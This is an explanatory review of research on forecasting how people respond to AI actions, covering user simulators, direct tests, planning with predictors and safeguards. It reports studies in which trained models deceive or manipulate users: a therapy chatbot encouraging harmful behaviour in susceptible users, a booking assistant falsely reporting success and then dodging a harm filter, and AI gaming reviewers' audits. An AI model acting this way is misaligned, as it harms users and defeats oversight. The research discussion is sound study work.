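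Mehri and colleagues paired simulators by choosing one of the two at random for each conversation. This helps if each shows some behaviour the other lacks. The best pair closed about 9% of the remaining gap on coding and 3% on writing, relative to the difference between two groups of real users. Pairs of similar simulators matched real users less well than the better simulator alone. Most of the 24 simulators behaved much like one another, and random mixing can't supply behaviour that neither simulator shows. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed terse and commanding users and produced too many friendly and grateful ones.

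### Users of older assistants

Fine-tuned simulators are trained on conversations between people and earlier assistants. The logs used to train Suh and colleagues' simulator date from April 2023 to May 2024 and record conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so they are off-policy data for any assistant in training now.

Training makes this worse, because the assistant keeps changing. Suppose it starts to ask several questions before writing anything. If few assistants in the logs did this, the simulator has few examples to learn from and may keep answering where real users would give up. Reinforcement learning would then reward the assistant for asking even more. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a turn or two, so that fewer errors build up. But an assistant trained this way may not learn to ask a question whose benefit comes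 several turns later. They also suggest collecting new conversations with the updated assistant and retraining the simulator, but this requires much of the data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

People also adapt to the assistants they use. Someone who has learned that newer assistants can handle long jobs may write one detailed brief instead of five short messages, and a simulator fitted to older logs is unlikely to predict this. Suh and colleagues also ran a test with a second simulator, fine-tuned on separate conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The assistant trained with the older logs still did best, which is somewhat reassuring but shows only that the benefit carried over to another simulator.

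Measurements of real people become outdated too. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82% to 84% of τ-bench tasks when leading models played the customers, and in 63.6% when people did. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the apparent gap between simulators and people may be a difference between the two agents. Phan and colleagues also found that agents trained with their simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine unfamiliar simulators, but they did not test those agents with people.

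Old logs also limit what researchers can check. Gul and colleagues gave their detector only the user's messages. When it was also given the assistant's replies, it identified every simulated conversation, because the assistant in the simulations wrote differently from those in the logs. Their measure of naturalness therefore doesn't test whether a message is a believable answer to the reply before it, which is the central question for a response map. Jiang and Wang's audit found no language-model study that had scored forecasts of real people's responses to assigned moves.

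## Testing forecasts on real people

Jiang and Wang count an experiment as a direct test of a response forecast only if the AI or an experimenter chooses the action, a real person responds, and the researchers compare that response with a forecast. The forecast may use only the proposed action and what is known when the AI acts. One study they examined predicted people's trust in a robot partly from the outcome of the robot's latest action, which the robot could not have known when choosing it. The predictor also can't train on a response until the researchers have scored the forecast of it.

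### Tests that measure something else

Doing well at a task is different from predicting how people will do it. *CogJev* (2026) compared how well models predicted people's choices in psychology experiments with how much reward the models earned in the same tasks. One model, Laya, ranked second at predicting people in one of the tasks, but when it played by itself, it stopped immediately in every episode and earned nothing. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found a similar gap in negotiations between language models. By the middle of a negotiation, the agents had often worked out what the other side valued, but the final price mostly followed the first price mentioned.

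Recognising someone's current state of mind is also a separate skill from predicting how a conversation will continue. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on excerpts from counselling and persuasion conversations. Most models identified what a speaker believed, wanted or felt at least 80% of the time. The researchers then gave the models only a description of those mental states and asked which of four continuations came next. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, although Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83%. This second task was unusually hard because the models couldn't see the conversation. Scores rose as the researchers restored more of it.

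Even a perfect score on that task would not be direct evidence, because the speakers in the recorded conversations chose for themselves what to say.

### What the audit found

Jiang and Wang examined 113 works published from 1999 to 2026, of which 106 reported an evaluation they could classify:

| What the main evaluation measured | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
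| Whether the system achieved its goal | 40 |
| What follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responded to an assigned action | 9 |

Only two of the nine works in the last row scored an eligible forecast. Five had partial evidence, such as a model scored on the data used to fit it, and two measured responses without scoring a forecast. All nine came from robotics or tutoring. The audit covered every experiment in the 25 works on language models, not just the main one, and none of the works qualified. In three of these works, people interacted with a system or played a role, but those experiments measured outcomes such as game results and ratings.

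The audit can't show how common direct tests are. One author, who knew the hypothesis, coded the whole sample, starting from classifications proposed by language models. A second author rechecked the decisive cases without seeing the first author's codes. They agreed on seven of the nine grades and identified the same two direct tests. The authors also broadened their written rule for including papers after assembling the sample, though they say this added and removed none. A bigger worry is that the original search missed both qualifying studies. The authors found them only by looking specifically for work that might meet their conditions, so there may well be others.

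The sample also leaves out economists' research on forecasting experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Nearly all the studies were randomised. On 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021 in standardised units, compared with 0.040 for always forecasting no effect and 0.035 for forecasting the average effect from the other papers. Language models can therefore forecast some responses to assigned actions. But these are average effects on groups, whereas an assistant choosing its next message needs to predict how one person with a particular history will respond.

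### The two studies that qualified

The first used Refraction, a game in which children learn fractions by splitting laser beams. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, collected data from 11,300 players. Up to six times, the game chose the next concept at random from those allowed, and the player then attempted two to four levels on it. The researchers fitted models that predicted how someone would play next, including whether they would quit. Each model assumed that a player moves between a fixed number of hidden states. The researchers did not define these states in advance, so the models were direct predictors.

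They scored the models by *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what players did, on data not used for fitting. They also used each model to choose an order of concepts, and estimated how many concepts players would complete in that order. As the number of hidden states rose from 5 to 20, the log-likelihood kept improving, but the estimated number of completed concepts peaked at 10 states and then fell.

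The likelihood depends on how well a model predicts every recorded detail of play, including details that don't affect which concept to offer next. Mandel and colleagues compare this to a tea-making robot that predicts a kettle's exact temperature when it only needs to predict whether the water is boiling. A model can improve its likelihood by predicting irrelevant details better, yet lead to worse choices.

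The rewards were estimates from the random logs, not results from releasing each policy. The method, *importance sampling*, uses the players who happened to get the concepts a policy would have chosen, and gives them more weight the less likely that match was. If two choices matched, each with a one in four chance, whatever happened to that player afterwards counts 16 times. Few players match a policy all the way through, so the estimates are noisy, and chance may explain part of the fall.

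The researchers released the policy based on 10 states. In a trial with 2,000 new players, it scored 32% higher on their measure of concepts completed than either a random order or the game designers' order. They didn't release the policies based on 15 or 20 states, so they didn't check the fall directly. They compared only models of different sizes, and every model received the assigned concept, so the scores don't show how much knowing the concept helped.

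In the other study, *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), 32 people watched a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. In each setting, the researchers randomly assigned which two tasks a participant would see and whether the machine would succeed or fail at both. Before and after the demonstrations, participants rated how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks. The table gives the average error of several predictors, with trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

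| Predictor | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One trust level for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Bayesian learner | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Recurrent network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Bayesian learner with learned correction | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

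The Bayesian learner is a mental-state model because it assumes that people have beliefs about what the robot can do and update them by the rules of probability. The recurrent network instead learns from the data how trust changes. The two models did about equally well. A third model, which adds a learned correction to the Bayesian update, had the lowest error in every column, though its lead was often within the margin of error. An error of 0.16 is about one point on the seven-point scale participants used.

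These scores include the ratings from before the demonstrations, so they partly measure how well each predictor guessed people's initial trust. Participants saw only two demonstrations per setting and reported their trust without having to rely on the robot. The new tasks were similar to the old ones. When Soh and colleagues applied a fitted model to a task far outside its data, it forecast trust of 0.83 that the robot could "navigate to the moon".

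### A direct test for a negotiation assistant

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment, not yet carried out, in which an assistant negotiates with a person and the researchers test one turn. They write two complete messages in advance, one conceding an item and one restating the offer with a justification. They then fit three predictors to data from earlier participants. One uses the conversation so far and the message, one uses only the conversation, and one forecasts each message's average acceptance rate. The researchers freeze all three and record their forecasts before a coin toss decides which message to send. The outcome Y is 1 if the person accepts on the next turn, and 0 if they leave or reply without accepting.

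The researchers score each forecast p with the *Brier score*, (p − Y)², where lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Log-likelihood has this property too, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, whereas the Brier score is never worse than 1. In *CogJev*, one model rounded its probabilities to two decimal places and sometimes gave 0% to a choice that a person then made, which made its average log score infinitely bad on five of nine sets of predictions.

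Suppose half the negotiations are warm and half are cold, and the conversation reveals which. This time, conceding does help, and the full predictor's forecasts are exactly right:

| Predictor | Warm, concede | Warm, restate | Cold, concede | Cold, restate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and message | 90% | 70% | 40% | 10% | 0.158 |
| Conversation only | 80% | 80% | 25% | 25% | 0.174 |
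| Message only | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 0.234 |

In one cold negotiation, the coin picks the concession and the person accepts. The squared error is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 for the full predictor, 0.56 for the conversation-only predictor and 0.12 for the message-only predictor. The message-only predictor is the worst overall but did best here because the person did something unlikely. The researchers therefore average the differences in error over many participants. The full predictor passes only if it beats both others and the 95% interval for each difference is above zero.

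Beating the conversation-only predictor shows that knowing the message improves the forecast, and beating the message-only predictor shows that knowing the conversation improves on simply forecasting each message's average acceptance rate. In the earlier example where conceding had no effect, a perfect predictor would score 0.16, easily beating the message-only predictor's 0.25. But it would only tie with the conversation-only predictor, because the choice of message made no difference.

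If the true rates were as in the table, the study would need about 310 participants for an 80% chance of passing the first comparison. With effects half as large, it would need about 1,350. It needs this many because, although conceding raises acceptance by 20 or 30 points in the table, the conversation-only forecasts are off by only 10 or 15 points, and these errors become small when squared.

Some replies may be missing, and the people who sent them may differ from the rest. The forecasts are already on record, so the researchers can work out how much this could change the result. If the reply in the cold negotiation were missing, for example, they would know that the full predictor's advantage over the conversation-only one was either 0.20, if the person accepted, or −0.10, if they did not. The researchers can calculate the result with the lower figure for every missing reply and again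 with the higher one, and the actual result must lie within that range.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case where one comparison alone would mislead. The study came out after the audit's search and appears to meet all three conditions with language models. It used a Swedish trial of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination, including a payment of 200 kronor. The researchers fine-tuned four models on data from a fifth of the participants and scored the models' forecasts for 4,972 others. The models' squared error was 15% to 17% lower than that of a forecast using each treatment's average vaccination rate, which is equivalent to the message-only predictor.

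However, the same models predicted that the payment would have an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, but the measured effect was 4.7. Across all five treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, no better than forecasting no effect. The models had learned who was likely to get vaccinated, mainly from four questions about attitudes to vaccines, and a simple regression on those questions did as well. The Brier score barely reflected the failure, because a 5-point effect changes it by only about 0.002.

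The measured effects are uncertain, so the models may have learned slightly more about the treatments than this suggests. These models were also much weaker than the ones Vivalt tested. But a model that is accurate on average across many studies can still forecast a particular one badly.

### Longer and harder tests

A single turn can't show whether a predictor anticipates how people adapt to an AI. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a candid assistant or one that praises everything, and record at the start what the predictor forecasts for the next eight weeks. In the last week, both groups could receive the same praise for the same draft. If the groups respond differently, the difference comes from their earlier experience with their assistant, and the researchers can check whether the predictor forecast it. They would need to keep track of people who stop using the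 assistant, since quitting is one of the responses to predict.

Rare responses hardly affect an average score, even when they matter a lot. Suppose 1% of users delete an app after a certain message, and all of them belong to a tenth of users who each have a 10% risk. A predictor that identifies this group perfectly has a Brier score of 0.009, while one that always forecasts zero scores 0.010. A better test would recruit extra people in situations that seem risky, still assign the message at random, and compare the forecast number of deletions with the actual number. It would also need many people, because the true rate could still be about 1% even if none of 300 people deleted the app. Batistoni and colleagues had this problem in a second trial, in Ghana, where one group in the sample they used for estimating effects had only 3 vaccinated people out of 81. They couldn't distinguish any gain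 in precision from zero there.

People may also differ too much for an average to be useful. *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) describes three experiments on whether trust in a robot carries over to other tasks and settings. The results showed no systematic pattern because people's judgements varied so widely. This is a reason to doubt that the patterns Soh and colleagues found in 32 people hold generally.

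To test forecasts for individuals, researchers could give each person many randomly assigned messages and score that person's forecasts separately, although earlier messages may affect later responses. They should also add a stricter baseline, the conversation-only forecast adjusted by the message's average effect. In the negotiation example, this baseline is never off by more than 2.5 points, so the full predictor beats it by only 0.0006. Showing that a predictor can identify the people a concession would sway most requires either a very large study or people who differ more than those in this example.

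Testing forecasts on random messages also doesn't show how accurate they are for the messages an AI would choose. Suppose ten messages each have a true acceptance rate of 50%, and the forecasts have independent random errors of typically 10 points. If the AI sends the message with the highest forecast, that forecast will be about 65% on average, or 15 points too high, even if the forecasts are right on average across all ten messages. To measure this error, researchers can freeze the predictor, use it to choose a policy, record the forecast improvement, and randomly assign new users to that policy or the current one.

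Companies already run trials of this kind, known as A/B tests, and researchers have begun to compare simulators with the results. *UserArena* (2026) had eight simulators estimate how much a change in the ranking of products would affect clicks in an online shop. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 215% of the measured effect, and the closest was 71%. The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar and Perelli, 2026) correctly predicted the direction of 75% to 80% of results in 40 A/B tests, depending on the outcome measured. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants got the direction of effects right in three foreign-policy experiments but could misjudge their size. None of these simulators was used to choose the policies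 or treatments it was tested on, so the results don't include the extra error that comes from picking whichever option has the highest forecast.

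## Using forecasts to choose what the AI does

Planning with a direct predictor means searching for the AI policy that would earn the most reward if people responded as forecast. At each step t, the policy π picks an action aₜ given the history hₜ, and the predictor f gives the probabilities of the person's response xₜ. The planner looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ r(hₜ, aₜ, xₜ) ], with aₜ drawn from π(hₜ) and xₜ from f(hₜ, aₜ).

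Here r is the reward for one step, the sum runs over all the steps, and E is the average over many simulated interactions. Each action and response becomes part of the history, so it can affect every later response. The planner can therefore raise J by giving people something better or by changing them so that they respond in ways that score higher, and there is no term in the formula that separates the two.

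Suppose a news app shows a user one story a day and is scored by the number of clicks. The user clicks on 50% of science stories and 30% of partisan ones, but each partisan story they see makes them 2 percentage points more likely to click on the next partisan one, up to a limit of 80%. Over 30 days, science stories would earn 15 clicks on average and partisan stories 17.5, so a planner that looks 30 days ahead shows only partisan stories, even though nobody asked it to change the user's tastes. The predictor can forecast these clicks without representing tastes, as long as it has records showing that people who have seen many partisan stories click on more of them.

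### Plans that rely on the predictor's mistakes

The planner maximises the forecast reward, so it favours actions whose forecasts are too high. In the earlier example of ten equally good messages, this only made the forecast too optimistic, but it can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose an assistant can send either a familiar message with a 60% acceptance rate, confirmed by plenty of records, or one of 20 untested messages, each with a true acceptance rate of 50%. The forecasts for the untested messages have independent errors, typically of 10 percentage points.

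The highest of those 20 forecasts will be about 69% on average. There is a 97% chance that at least one exceeds 60%, in which case the planner picks a worse message over the better one. Comparing more messages makes the overestimate larger, since the best of 1,000 such forecasts would average about 82%. If better data reduced the typical error to 3 points, the planner would make the wrong choice less than 1% of the time. Sending the overrated message would expose the mistake, whereas the simulated robot's pessimistic forecast kept it from trying to merge and so from discovering its error.

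### Influence learned from behaviour

An AI can learn a strategy for influencing people from records in which nobody used that strategy. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked together. They applied offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action from existing records alone. They then changed the scoring so that a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it.

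The trained agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner, and in one game the partner dropped an onion and served the soup. No recorded player had done this to steer a partner. Some had put plates down by mistake and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. The learning method combined these behaviours. In tests with 10 people, the agent scored higher than agents that imitated the recorded players.

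In a second experiment, the agent also learned a summary of its partner's recent behaviour, much like the one in the air-hockey study. Tomato soup was worth more than onion soup, so the agent blocked the way to the onions when its partner seemed to be heading there, and went back to its own work once the partner turned to tomatoes. Its advantage with people came from changing what they did, since it did no better than the other agents when the researchers replaced the person with a program that always fetched onions.

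In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users, who rated it thumbs up or thumbs down. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but some, whom the prompts described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved of encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

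A language model generated the users' ratings from prompts the researchers had written, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that an AI can learn through training to pick out such people, if they exist and can be identified from the conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that used a direct predictor to choose messages for real people. A model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion on a political issue. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the average change of opinion by 2.3 percentage points for open-source chatbots, and one small model went from about 6 points to 9. The gain was only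 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to matter.

With the open-source chatbots, using the planner lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Its predictor did not forecast accuracy, and it did not reward inaccuracy either. The selected replies contained more factual claims, which seems to be what persuaded people. Telling a chatbot to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product.

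A robot can also influence people to learn what they want. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen robot that doesn't know which of 30 meals its partner is making. It looks a few moves ahead for situations in which people with different goals would act differently. It then does the jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and leaves its partner the steps that reveal the recipe. In simulation, the pair needed an average of 0.7 extra steps for a meal of about 19 steps, compared with 7 to 11 for the alternatives. The simulated partner followed recipes that the robot knew, and the human partner in two demonstrations was one of the researchers. The method needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one, so a direct predictor could replace it only if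 there were another way to tell which responses are informative.

### What single conversations fail to forecast

Most measurements of AI persuasion come from single conversations that researchers paid people to have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply, since its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. An AI restricted to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. AI also raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional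 fundraisers.

When Hackenburg's team contacted the participants again after a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. A predictor fitted to answers given straight after a conversation could be accurate about those answers but overestimate the lasting change in opinion nearly sevenfold.

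It would also need to forecast whether the conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. After four ordinary weeks, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Some of the people with an unmodified chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

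| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, although the effect on the broader attitude scale was barely statistically significant. The two studies found similar effects for single conversations. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or 12% of its range, which is close to the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on their scale.

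Suppose a designer had tried to forecast the covert campaign's effect from that of the open conversation. Having the covert chatbot raised the share of people who met at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points. Multiplying this by the open conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations gives a forecast of 0.18, about five times the measured effect. The rest of the gap between the open and covert effects must come from how people responded to the arguments they met. The covert mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and many came long before the final survey. Meeting more of them didn't seem to make people more persuaded. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations containing persuasion attempts as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further.

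Repetition may matter more for other kinds of influence. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that manipulative messages still affected people's behaviour a week later, and that people recovered less after repeated exposure.

Users found the covert chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, which a forecast of attitudes would miss. A planner that had only forecasts from single conversations would therefore overrate covert persuasion, both by exaggerating its effect and by ignoring the users it drives away. However, Velez and colleagues tested a fixed, deliberately restrained instruction and did not train the chatbot to discover which mentions worked on whom, so their result is not an upper limit on what an AI that plans with a good predictor could achieve.

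### The case against modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on advanced AI that contains little or no information about people. Their term "human models" covers direct predictors as well as models of mental states. One of their examples is a system that predicts whether people would approve of an outcome.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport system, and half of its designs are good. Reviewers approve 95% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, so about 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI learns what reviewers like and 80% of its bad designs are approved, only about 54% of the approved designs are good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence between the AI's output and the audit.

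They also worry about bugs. An AI with a faulty objective and no knowledge of people might waste its effort on puzzles, whereas one that knows what people value and how they make mistakes could do much more damage, because it could use that knowledge to hide its activity or manipulate its operators. Two further concerns are that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that it might act as an agent with its own goals, though they consider the added risk from such agents small.

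Kumar and Garrabrant raise several objections to their own case for avoiding human modelling. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, since even a transport system has to serve passengers. Puzzles can carry information about whoever wrote them. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many jobs well, so developers who avoid it could fall behind. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their case decisive, but they think developers should decide early whether to model people, because it is worth doing only if it is done very well.

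The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to identify susceptible users from ratings alone, without being given a separate model of users. This suggests that removing the predictor from an AI's design is not enough to prevent this if the AI's reward still depends on how people respond. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal is most practical for tasks such as proving theorems, where a program can check the answer.

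### Whether a direct predictor is safer

A direct predictor doesn't protect against the audit problem, because an AI can use forecasts of approval to get bad work approved. A mental-state model can work out how to influence someone in a situation nobody has recorded. A direct predictor is unreliable there, but an AI using one may still try new ways to influence people. Hong's agent built a new strategy out of familiar pieces, and a planner may prefer an untried action precisely because the forecast is wrong.

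Direct predictors are harder to inspect than mental-state models. Suppose a navigation app is designed to get more drivers to take route A, and it finds that a vague warning about the bridge on route C does this. A mental-state model would predict that drivers switch because they believe the bridge is closed. If the bridge is open, the designers can see that the plan depends on a false belief and forbid such plans. A direct predictor would show only that more drivers choose A after the warning. The mental-state model's explanation could be wrong, but the designers can check it by asking drivers what they believed.

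With either model, designers can examine what the AI says. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a language model uses manipulative tactics and how much those tactics change people's beliefs and decisions, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and look for a political slant. This should detect the effects of an instruction that applies to every user. It could easily miss behaviour like that of the therapy chatbot, which treated 98% of users well, unless the prompts resembled those of the other 2%.

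On balance, a direct predictor is harder to inspect and not clearly safer. Its safety depends mostly on the reward and the limits designers put on the planner.

### What safeguards need from the predictor

One safeguard is to penalise changes in what people prefer. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) score each recommended item under three sets of preferences: the person's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if the system had shown items at random. The planner maximises the sum of the three scores.

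In the news example, adding only the second score is enough to change the plan. Partisan stories get 17.5 clicks, plus the 9 they would have gotten with the user's original tastes, for a total of 26.5. Science stories get 15 + 15 = 30, so the app shows science.

The researchers tested this on simulated users. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, and the planner used that model in place of the users. The table compares the model's scores for two planned policies with their true scores.

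| Policy | Engagement, forecast | Engagement, true | Sum of three scores, forecast | Sum of three scores, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 6.49 | 6.40 | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| With penalty | 5.78 | 5.48 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The penalised policy gave up some engagement and scored much higher on the sum, as expected, because the planner had maximised that sum. For the unpenalised policy, the model predicted engagement almost exactly but predicted a total more than twice the true one, because it underestimated how far the policy would move people from their original and undisturbed preferences. Checking only the click forecasts would have missed this error. The planner's search probably doesn't fully explain it, because the model also overrated a policy that the researchers had trained on the true users (it predicted 8.91, and the true total was 6.33).

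This safeguard requires the predictor to forecast preferences far ahead, under both the new policy and the baseline, but the records don't contain preferences. Carroll and colleagues infer them by assuming a formula for how preferences lead to choices, which puts part of a mental-state model back into the predictor. Designers could penalise changes in behaviour instead, as in the news example, but they could not then tell whether a user's tastes had changed or the user had learned where to find good stories. The baseline is also debatable, because a random feed is only a stand-in for being left alone. The penalty applies equally to changes that people would welcome, such as a new interest in science.

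A second safeguard keeps the AI close to behaviour in the records, which requires the predictor to indicate how well the data cover each action. In the example with 20 untested messages, the planner could subtract 20 points from each untested message's forecast. It would then wrongly drop the familiar message about 3% of the time instead of 97%. But if one untested message would really persuade 75% of people, the planner would usually not choose it, because that message's forecast would have to be more than 5 points too high to beat the familiar message after the deduction.

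Keeping the AI's actions close to those in the records protects against forecast errors more than against influence. Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the recorded players did not take. Their agent still learned to steer its partners, because it built a new strategy from familiar moves. If the records include successful manipulation, staying close to them preserves it.

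Designers can also limit which responses the planner may optimise, for example by counting only immediate ones, so that it gains nothing later from changing someone's tastes. A news app that planned ten days ahead would choose science stories, with 5 expected clicks against 3.9 for the alternative. In the recommender simulation, planning only for the next choice still shifted preferences, though less than long-range planning did. A short horizon doesn't help when the immediate response is the problem. The therapy chatbot learned from single-reply conversations to encourage harmful behaviour.

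Excluding particular behaviour has a similar weakness, because designers need a predictor or judge that recognises every form of that behaviour. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. The researchers had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

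It may be easier to reward a result that influence alone can't produce. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that can make a decision itself or refer it to a person, such as a doctor, whose judgement depends on how the AI presents its advice. The loss is the error in the final decision plus a penalty for consulting the person. Suppose the error rate is 12% if the AI decides alone, 9% if a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis first, and 7% if the doctor knows only that the AI has referred the case. With a penalty of 3 percentage points, the losses are 12, 12 and 10 respectively, so the AI should refer the case and withhold its diagnosis. With a penalty of 6, they are 12, 15 and 13, so the AI should decide alone.

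The method learns to predict these outcomes directly, and designers can change the cost or the measure of error without retraining the predictor. Its forecasts only have to give the right average loss for the policies being compared, not the exact probability of every response. Getting that average right requires records that cover each way of presenting advice. In tests that included records of radiologists working with AI, the method did as well as the alternatives or better.

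The AI still influences the doctor, but gains from doing so only when the final decision improves. This depends on someone eventually learning the correct diagnosis, and a user's opinion of basic income has no equivalent to check it against. The theory also assumes that the AI's policy doesn't change which cases arise or how doctors respond to a given presentation, so it doesn't cover a doctor who gradually comes to rely on the AI and loses the skill to correct it.

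## What predicted behaviour says about what people want

Most AI products have no correct answer, such as a diagnosis, to check their results against, so their designers judge them by what users do, such as what they click on, buy or accept. An accurate forecast of those actions can still be a poor guide to what users want.

### The pantry that restocks what people eat

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer wants owners to enjoy the pantry in the long run, so that they recommend it or buy another. The pantry always remembers to order milk, and it finds new foods that the owner likes. But this owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to keep only a few small bags at home. The pantry detects that the Doritos always get eaten and gradually switches to more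 and larger bags, so the owner ends up eating far more of them than they want to.

A pantry that uses eating records to predict what its owner will eat may be perfectly accurate without showing whether the owner is happy about it. Suppose two owners each finish a bag of Doritos on 90% of the evenings when there is one in the cupboard. One is happy about this and the other regrets it every time. Their records are the same, so the pantry makes the same forecast for both, and more data only brings that forecast closer to 90%.

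*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) has a short proof that applies here. If a method that uses only these records orders large bags with probability q, it makes the right choice for the contented owner with probability q and for the regretful one with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to one, so the method is wrong at least half the time for at least one owner, however long the records are. The proof doesn't apply if the method has other evidence, such as a reliable statement from the owner. The regretful owner's old shopping habits were also evidence, since someone who buys only small bags probably wants to limit what they eat. The pantry stopped that evidence from accumulating when it took over the shopping.

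Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem*. The designers need to know a mental state that their data don't contain, so they have to infer it from behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only if they know how fast sound travels through the water. Forecasting the next echo more accurately would not give them the distance. Similarly, the designers need a theory of how what people want leads to what they do.

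An AI that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' reports faces the same problem. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, and an AI that predicts their reports will reproduce those errors. An assistant that anticipates how a tired radiologist will respond should predict these errors, but an AI that replaces the radiologist should not make them.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main real-world evidence is an audit of Facebook. The News Feed ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the auditors allowed for how much the posts interested the user. In a survey, users said they valued posts from friends of their own race and other races equally, though they may have given the answer they thought respectable. Hasty clicking seems at least partly responsible for the lower ranking,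 because the auditors did not see the same pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

Surveys are too expensive to run on every user, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample and applying the results to similar people. A pantry company might learn that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that 18-year-old athletes mostly don't. Designers can also compare quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. Giving the slower actions more weight reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because even slow actions are partly automatic. To estimate what a fully deliberate user would choose, designers would need a mathematical model of how the bias shrinks as people deliberate more, and psychologists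 have built few such models.

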